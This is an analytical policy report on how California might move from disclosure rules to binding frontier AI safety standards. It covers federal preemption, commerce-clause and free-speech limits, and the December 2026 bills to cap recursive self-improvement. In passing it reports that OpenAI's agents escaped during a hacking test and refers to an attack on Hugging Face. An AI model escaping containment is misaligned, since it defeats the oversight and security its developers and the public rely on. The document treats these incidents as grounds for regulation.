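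California could create a specialized regulator. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot initiative that would create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority over frontier AI companies. Such a body could build expertise that an agency with many other duties might never acquire, though it would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies and the verifiers.

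Independence would also offer some protection against politics. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, said in June that the Trump administration's priorities seemed to have shifted toward "taking down Anthropic" and warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors," according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He was concerned about the federal government, but a California governor could also be tempted to go easy on a donor or punish a critic. Leaving standards to the companies avoids this danger entirely, whether or not they know more than the state.

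The more discretion officials have, the more room there is for favoritism. There is much more room when they judge whether a company's plan is good enough than when they enforce a rule such as "no internet connection." California therefore cannot fully satisfy both those who want flexible standards and those who distrust the officials applying them. As compromises, Anthropic suggests that the agency could be required to treat equally capable models the same way and to ask a court for a remedy instead of imposing one. Because courts are slow, the agency could get a provisional order if a catastrophe were imminent, and the order would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it.

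## Could federal law or the courts block state standards?

Congress could block a California safety standard by passing a law, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed one. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by forbidding states to regulate a subject. Judges can also infer preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. Federal agency regulations can also override state law, but only if Congress authorized the agency to issue them.

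### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials and does not by itself override a state statute. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws."

The White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), pressured states in other ways. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue them and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to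 explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

A leaked draft criticized SB 53 by name, but the published order did not mention it. Bullock thought the omission lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo of January 9, according to S&P Global. The department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act in May with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." A state under legal pressure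 can give up a standard without losing in court, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused Colorado's change.

In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory would also fit a frontier safety standard poorly because it depends on deception. If California required models to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe, a refusal would withhold information from the user without deceiving anyone.

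Bullock expected the threat to funding to influence states more than the lawsuits would. An estimated $21 billion or more in broadband money was at risk nationwide. But he quoted two other commentators who thought wealthy states such as California could afford to go without their share and keep enforcing their laws. Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

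### What Congress might do

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill, according to LawAI. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually joined him. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

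They followed it on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for transparency, audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this clause is aimed at SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

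This wording would threaten disclosure rules more clearly than safety standards. A rule that keeps test computers off the internet is not about transparency, auditing or incident reporting, so California could argue that it survives. But the state would struggle to enforce the rule if it could not require a verifier to check compliance or a developer to report an escape. A developer could also argue that the rule obstructs the federal scheme, in which a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

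The word "new" is another problem, because if it means obligations created after the federal law, SB 53 might survive while the later GovOps proposal would not. The sponsors evidently wanted to preempt SB 53, but a court would start with the text.

The bill would replace some of the state requirements it blocked. Developers in its top tier, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would have to hire an IVO to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Firm B, the invented developer with $900 million in annual revenue, would fall well short of that tier, even though the bill measures size over three years. It might face an annual audit of its compliance with its framework. But if the preemption clause stopped California from requiring more, Firm B would not have to have an independent verifier judge whether its models were safe enough.

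The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. Rep. Trahan's office describes this power as the only way for a "federal actor" to restrict a model on those grounds. That wording does not rule out a state shutdown order, though a developer would probably argue that a state order interferes with the federal power.

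On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. This would suit California much better, but someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. If the federal law required reports of every loss of control within 72 hours, and California required them within 24 hours but only when the model reached an outside computer, California's rule would be faster but narrower. Who would decide is still an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast.

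If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could veto a bill that protects stronger state rules, and Democrats could refuse to pass one that does not. A stalemate therefore seems more likely than broad preemption in 2027, although a preemption clause could still pass as part of a larger bill that both sides need.

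### Federal oversight already in place

The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal program for examining frontier models before release. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House briefly considered requiring developers to prove such models safe, according to CSIS. The final order only invites developers to participate in the program. The Commerce Department's AI testing center also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

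None of this conflicts with a state standard on its face, because a developer can give federal officials up to 30 days with a model and also run California's tests. The best argument for a conflict comes from *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). In that case, a federal regulation deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices, and the Supreme Court held that it overrode a lawsuit claiming a car should have had an airbag. A developer could argue that the voluntary program likewise reflects a federal decision to leave the choice to companies. But the car regulation carried out an act of Congress that authorized binding safety standards, and the June order has no comparable safety statute for frontier models behind it.

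The program's secrecy could conflict with state disclosure requirements. A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records on the program, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. If a state required developers to hand over every test result, some might hold classified results that they could not legally share. California could avoid this with an exception for classified information.

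Export controls, by contrast, are binding. CSIS reports that on June 12 the federal government issued a directive blocking access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who are not US citizens. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. A state rule requiring Anthropic to give a foreign evaluator access to those models would have conflicted with the directive, which would have prevailed if it was lawful. The state could still have required an evaluation by US citizens. LawAI has criticized the use of "potentially legally questionable authorities" against an AI company without due process and wants Congress to fix the problem.

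The White House also reached an accord with AI companies in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can agree to those terms, but doing so does not exempt them from state law.

### When federal compliance counts in California

SB 53 already lets developers avoid duplicate rules on incident reporting. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the designated federal rules complies with the state's reporting requirements by following them. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rules stop meeting the conditions.

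The designated rules do not have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state could receive less information. The clause covers only incident reports, so developers must still publish their frameworks. The June order would be a poor candidate for designation because it concerns access to models, not incident reporting.

Lawmakers could put a similar clause in a bill on safety standards, but officials would find it harder to judge whether a federal standard is equivalent to the state's. They can easily compare a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one, but would have more trouble deciding whether a federal test by five biologists over 20 days is as good as a state test by ten biologists over ten days.

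### A California rule for training in Texas

In his December order, Trump accused states of regulating beyond their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has not acted. This limit, the dormant commerce clause, mainly stops states from favoring in-state businesses.

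The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs raised under conditions the state considered cruel, wherever the farm was. Most of the cost fell on farmers outside California, because the state imports nearly all of its pork. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. As Bullock reads the majority opinion, such laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

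A safety standard that treated San Francisco and Seattle developers alike would easily pass that test. The standard would be hard to call protectionist anyway, since so much of the industry is in California.

Challengers would rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even a law that treats everyone alike can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The law in that case required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that state proposals such as New York's were unlikely to deliver much safety. Bullock answered that this is a policy judgment for legislators, and predicted that the best-known state frontier laws would survive. He is probably right about those laws, but the argument remains viable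 because four of the nine justices in *Ross* would have let the pork producers continue with their *Pike* claim.

A technical standard would be a larger burden than a disclosure law. A developer can publish the same framework for every state, but it could not comply with both states if one required it to keep agents' logs for five years and the other required it to delete them after one. California's defense in such a case would be stronger if it could show a real safety benefit, and the attack on Hugging Face helps it do so.

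The rule's wording matters most when a developer trains its models outside California. Suppose a Seattle company trains and tests its models in Texas. California could ban the company from selling a model in the state unless it had isolated that model during dangerous tests. That rule would be much like the pork law, because it sets a condition on sales in the state. A rule that governed how the company ran its Texas computers, even if it had no customers, staff or equipment in California, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork law from one that directly regulated out-of-state deals by people with no connection to the state.

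But the legally safer wording would not cover unreleased models, such as the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. California has a clear connection to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. To reach the Seattle developer's internal tests, California could make the developer's right to sell any model in the state depend on how it tests all its models. That would require extending *Ross*, because the rule would cover more than the product on sale. No court has decided how far a state can go in regulating AI training elsewhere.

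### Compelled disclosure and free speech

The December order also directed Commerce to identify state laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 raises this issue because it makes companies write and publish documents, and the right to free speech includes some protection against forced speech.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter about other compelled statements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against California over notices it required pregnancy centers to post.

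In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, issued two rulings on laws that are closer to SB 53. *NetChoice v. Bonta* blocked a requirement that online companies assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. *X Corp. v. Bonta* blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Both were preliminary rulings that the laws probably violated the First Amendment.

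A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that the law similarly forces it to give an opinion on the disputed question of whether its product might contribute to mass deaths. California would answer that the 2024 cases concerned companies' views about other people's lawful speech, whereas a framework describes the hazards of the company's own product, much as a safety sheet does for an industrial chemical. The state's argument is strong for incident reports and test results, which are mostly factual, but weaker for assessments that call for judgment. No court has settled how these precedents apply to frontier AI frameworks.

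A rule on conduct avoids much of this problem. Courts generally let governments regulate business conduct even if the rules incidentally affect speech. For example, a newspaper must obey the fire code. A rule requiring a company to disconnect a test computer or encrypt a model's weights does not require the company to say anything.

Other safety standards come closer to regulating speech. If California prohibited the release of a model that gives useful instructions for growing a pathogen, a developer could argue that the state was censoring the model's answers. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer that publishes its weights could also argue that the weights themselves are protected speech, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer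 source code. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output or weights are protected speech. Even if it sided with the developers, California could still defend a narrow rule, because preventing mass casualties is about as strong a reason as a government can have.

A management-based standard would bring back some of the disclosure problem because the company would have to write a safety argument for the state. California could reduce the risk by asking for the argument as part of an application, as drug regulators do, and not requiring the company to publish it.

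### How the legal risk changes

Moving from disclosure to standards would probably lower the free speech risk and raise the interstate commerce risk. The ratings below are estimates because no court has ruled on requirements like these for frontier models.

| Rule | Free speech risk | Interstate commerce risk | Would the July text of the FRONTIER Act block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and risk summaries | Highest | Low | Probably, though SB 53 might survive as an existing law |
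| Disconnect computers used for dangerous tests | Low | Moderate; higher for labs in other states | Arguably not |
| Withhold a model that fails a bioweapons test | Moderate | Moderate | Arguably not |
| Let an IVO work inside the lab | Low, unless it must publish the company's opinions | Moderate | Probably |
| Shut down a model on a state order | Moderate | Highest, if customers in every state lose the model | Unclear |

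California could limit the damage from a loss in court by writing each requirement so that it works without the others. If a judge struck down the requirement for public risk summaries, for example, the isolation rule could stay in force. A developer could sue before the state penalized it, and a judge could suspend a requirement during the case. Even if California eventually won, the standard could therefore start a year or more late.

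## How far do the December 2026 bills carry the proposal?

Two state senators introduced AI safety bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session and nineteen days after GovOps published its report. The bills address the report's idea of limiting recursive self-improvement (RSI) in some detail, but they do less to advance its idea of a state minimum for safety and security. Senator Josh Becker's bill would limit one kind of research and, judging by press accounts, contains no general minimum. Senator Jerry McNerney's bills may contain one, but early reports give no details.

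### Becker's limits on self-improvement

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, is the author of the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News reported that its sponsors are Attorney General Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a sponsor promotes a bill, but only a legislator can introduce it. Becker's office calls the bill "AI pacing legislation" in a video dated December 4, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*.

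Under the bill, leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to making the models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a company can devote to RSI, and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter and could adjust them, according to Focal News.

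SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential and normally quarterly, and no outsider has to check them. Verified monthly reports would be a real improvement, but they would mostly show how a company divides its computing power, which is weak evidence about whether any particular test is secure.

A second San Francisco Focal article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a weaker bill. Cal OES could step in only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make developers use a percentage of their computing power to reduce risk, or delay the internal use of new models.

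Under the first account, companies would apparently have a limit to obey on the law's first day. Under the second, Cal OES would instead have a power it could use only after a finding, which the article attributes to "lawmakers." If that means a vote of the Legislature, Cal OES could be unable to act every autumn, because legislators normally leave Sacramento in September and return in January. If it means findings that the Legislature writes into the bill itself, Cal OES could act immediately.

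Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. The law would need a way to choose them. If it ranked companies by computing power, for example, the sixth-ranked company could run an equally dangerous project with no cap. Firm C, the hypothetical developer with $300 million in revenue, would probably fall outside the rules again, even if self-improvement were its whole business plan. GovOps wanted to cover such companies when they spend heavily on research.

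### McNerney's pause and the missing standards

McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations (IVOs). One of his new bills would temporarily pause the development of RSI, according to The San Francisco Focal. Another would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators that an earlier bill established. Those evaluators are almost certainly the IVOs.

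Neither description mentions standards, but KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would also "create safety standards" and ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. KTVU first credited the package to one unnamed lawmaker, then to "lawmakers" in that afternoon's version, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package's other measures, a moratorium on self-improving AI and stronger human oversight, match McNerney's two bills, so the standards and shutdown plans are probably his as well.

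If so, McNerney's oversight bill is the closest yet to what GovOps recommended. It would make verification compulsory, which SB 813 did not. But a bill can "create safety standards" by listing requirements, by telling an agency to write them, or by letting the IVOs decide what is adequate. The last option would be closer to Newsom's September idea than to the November report, because the state would not decide what level of safety is enough.

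The table compares the report's main recommendations with what the press has reported about the bills.

| GovOps recommendation | Becker's bill | McNerney's bills |
|---|---|---|
| State minimum for safety and security | Limits on RSI only | "Safety standards," probably; no details yet |
| Independent verification during training, development and deployment | Evaluators verify monthly reports | Continuous oversight by outside evaluators |
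| Power to cap RSI | A cap and a waiting period, which Cal OES could adjust | A temporary pause |
| Power to order an emergency shutdown | Possibly a power to limit research and delay internal use | Shutdown plans, probably; no reported power to order a shutdown |
| Reports on more kinds of incident | No reported change | No reported change |
| Coverage of low-revenue companies that invest heavily in AI research | The five labs moving fastest | No details yet |

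A shutdown plan is weaker than a power to order a shutdown, because a firm with an excellent plan for switching off its model could still decide not to use it.

Becker's bill would let an agency adjust particular limits but not write general standards. Cal OES could tighten the cap on RSI but could not use that power to make a developer encrypt its weights or disconnect its test computers. Firm B could still release a model that had given the firm's employees instructions for growing a pathogen.

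Bonta supports the bill as a way to address the underlying issues in his suit against OpenAI, but it matches those issues only loosely. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking abilities. Such a test need not use much computing power and is not an attempt to build a better model, so a cap on RSI would probably not have restricted it. The suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose incidents promptly, yet neither senator's bills are reported to widen SB 53's definition of an incident. Lawmakers could add a wider definition by amendment, which would be one of the easier parts of the report to put into law.

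### What a cap would have to measure

The headline of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits," which is a good comparison because a developer could not choose the cap, just as a driver cannot choose the speed limit. The cap would be a state-set standard in the same sense as the 41°F rule for restaurants, though it would apply to only one activity.

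McNerney's pause amounts to a cap of zero with an end date. Charlie Bullock of LawAI read the GovOps report as going about as far. In a comment that the Governor of California republished, he joked that he had not expected to find "we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six. The governor's office instead described a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a federal bill with a confusingly similar name, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

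All of these need a definition of RSI, and a cap also requires calculating how much of a firm's compute goes to RSI. Suppose Firm A runs 100,000 chips all month, or about 73 million chip-hours, and the state caps RSI at 10% of that. (These figures are invented.) The firm's AI agents use 2 million chip-hours to design and code experiments. Running the experiments uses another 15 million, and training the next model uses 30 million.

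| What counts as RSI | Chip-hours | Share | Under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' own work | 2 million | 3% | Pass |
| That work and the experiments | 17 million | 23% | Fail |
| All of that and the training run | 47 million | 64% | Fail |

The definition could matter more than the percentage. It would also have to specify how much human involvement exempts an experiment from the cap. If one employee clicks "approve" on each of 500 experiments a day, Firm A could argue that none of them counts.

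Another drawback of using a share is that the allowance grows with the company. If Firm A bought another 100,000 chips to serve chatbot customers, its RSI allowance would double from 7.3 million chip-hours to 14.6 million without its research becoming any safer. A limit in chip-hours would avoid this, but neither kind of limit would account for better methods. If researchers found a way to run each experiment with half the computing power, the same allowance would cover twice as many. Such improvements are the best reason for Cal OES to review the cap so often.

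An evaluator could check the total fairly well by counting chips and comparing the count with electricity bills and cloud invoices. Checking what the chips were doing is much harder, because the developer would label each job, and a run that improves a model's programming could be meant for customers, internal research, or both. An evaluator could pick 200 jobs at random and ask engineers to show what each was for, but would need access to code and internal messages to test the answers. Computers outside California would also have to count, or Firm A could move the work to Texas. Counting them would expose the cap to the legal arguments against regulating business in other states.

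The waiting period would be easier to enforce. An evaluator would need to know when the developer finished a model and which jobs used it afterward. A developer that improves its model slightly every week could still dispute which version is "new." But a 60-day wait, for example, would give evaluators time to find a flaw before it could spread to a successor model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, told The San Francisco Focal that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. A waiting period would slow that cycle directly, regardless of the share of chips used for it.

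### When a standard could start

Before any agency could adopt the GovOps report, a statute would have to name the agency in charge, define which companies it covers, authorize the agency to write rules, and set a penalty for breaking them.

The agency would then need money and staff. If it covered five labs, Becker's bill would produce 60 monthly reports a year, plus the quarterly reviews, and Cal OES would need people who could understand them. The Legislature can create a program without funding it. SB 1047, for instance, would have set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but only once a budget act provided the money. Governor-elect Becerra must propose his first budget by January 10, which will give an early indication of whether he plans to hire the necessary staff.

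Rulemaking comes next, unless lawmakers put the requirement in the statute. Public comment lasts at least 45 days, and the Office of Administrative Law, which checks that regulations are clear and lawful, then has 30 working days to review an ordinary regulation. Those two steps alone can take nearly three months, and Cal OES also has to answer the comments, so it could hardly adjust a cap every quarter this way. Becker's bill would have to allow a faster procedure, which would give companies and critics less time to point out mistakes.

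These are realistic earliest dates, assuming no judge suspends the law:

| | Limits in the statute | Standards an agency writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | January 1, 2028 | About July 2028 |
| Bill with an urgency clause | About June 2027 | About January 2028, or autumn 2027 through emergency regulations |

An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, even if the governor signed it in May. The July 2028 date depends on the agency having a draft ready when the law takes effect.

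A bill with an urgency clause takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of each house to pass, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Democrats had more seats than that in both houses last session, so it could pass if the party mostly votes together. The state constitution also bars urgency laws from creating an office or changing an office's duties. Opponents could use that restriction against an urgency bill that set up a new AI regulator.

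June 2027 would still be quick, because committees normally cannot hear a bill until the 31st day after its introduction (January 7 for these bills), and the Legislature often leaves difficult technology bills until the end of the session. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* includes the two 2026 bills by McNerney and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan. Emergency regulations could then take effect within weeks, but they normally expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them.

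AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, had asked Newsom to call a special session. A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, even without a two-thirds vote. If a special session ended on February 28, 2027, its laws would take effect on May 30, seven months before an ordinary bill would. The senators used the regular session instead, though Becerra could still call a special one.

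### Becerra's change of position

Becerra will almost certainly be the governor who signs or vetoes these bills, because Newsom leaves office on January 4, three days before committees can normally hear them.

In September, on the day of Newsom's executive order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had backed firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements Newsom called for that day. By November 19, Becerra had won the election. He said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest," and that this "begins to change in January."

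His later statement promised four specific measures: standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Becker's bill would deliver only verification, mostly of figures on computing power. Its main subject, RSI, was not among the measures he promised, although he did say he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to." He may therefore want a different bill, or large amendments to these. McNerney's package looks closer to what he promised, if its standards prove substantial.

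Organized opposition to the new bills has barely had time to form, but the fights over earlier bills are a reasonable guide. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, and it opposed SB 813 unless amended. Winshell found that lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed. Companies have more reason to fight this time, because a cap on research would interfere with a lab's plans far more than a duty to publish documents would. Anthropic has warned that RSI could lead to humans losing control of AI, but that warning doesn't commit it to accepting a percentage chosen by Cal OES.

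Opponents could weaken the bill without changing the cap by narrowing the definition of RSI until it covered only the agents' own work, as in the first row of the Firm A example. The Legislature narrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident in much the same way.

### The proposed AI Safety Commission

A proposed ballot initiative would have bypassed the Legislature and created a California AI Safety Commission. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed the initiative in January 2026. Seven appointed commissioners with expertise in fields such as AI safety or corporate governance would have regulated companies doing substantial AI research in California. Coverage would have depended partly on a company's valuation, the capital it had raised and its spending, so a laboratory with little revenue could have qualified.

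Each company would have submitted a plan for dealing with harms including job losses, safety risks and loss of control. The commission would have reviewed the plans and issued annual certifications based on the best practices it identified. It could also have written regulations, certified evaluators, issued emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delayed an expansion of a system's abilities. This arrangement is close to a full management-based standard, with an official who can reject a bad plan. Covering such a wide range of harms was a weakness, because a commission judging both unemployment and bioweapons risk needs two very different kinds of expert.

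The initiative was much clearer about money and penalties than the reported December bills. The analyst expected state costs of tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties on the companies would generally cover. The annual assessment could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue from California, and fines for certain violations could reach 20% of that revenue. If Firm A had $600 million in revenue from California, it would pay up to $3 million a year and risk a fine of up to $120 million. Executives could have faced personal penalties of up to $1 million per violation and, for some willful conduct, two to six years in prison.

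The initiative did not become law. Sponsors of an initiative statute needed about 547,000 valid signatures in 2026. They normally have 180 days to collect them, and that period would have ended around the beginning of August. They would probably have to start again, and the next regular ballot for initiatives is in November 2028. Rules passed by initiative can also be harder to update, because the Legislature generally cannot amend them without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it.
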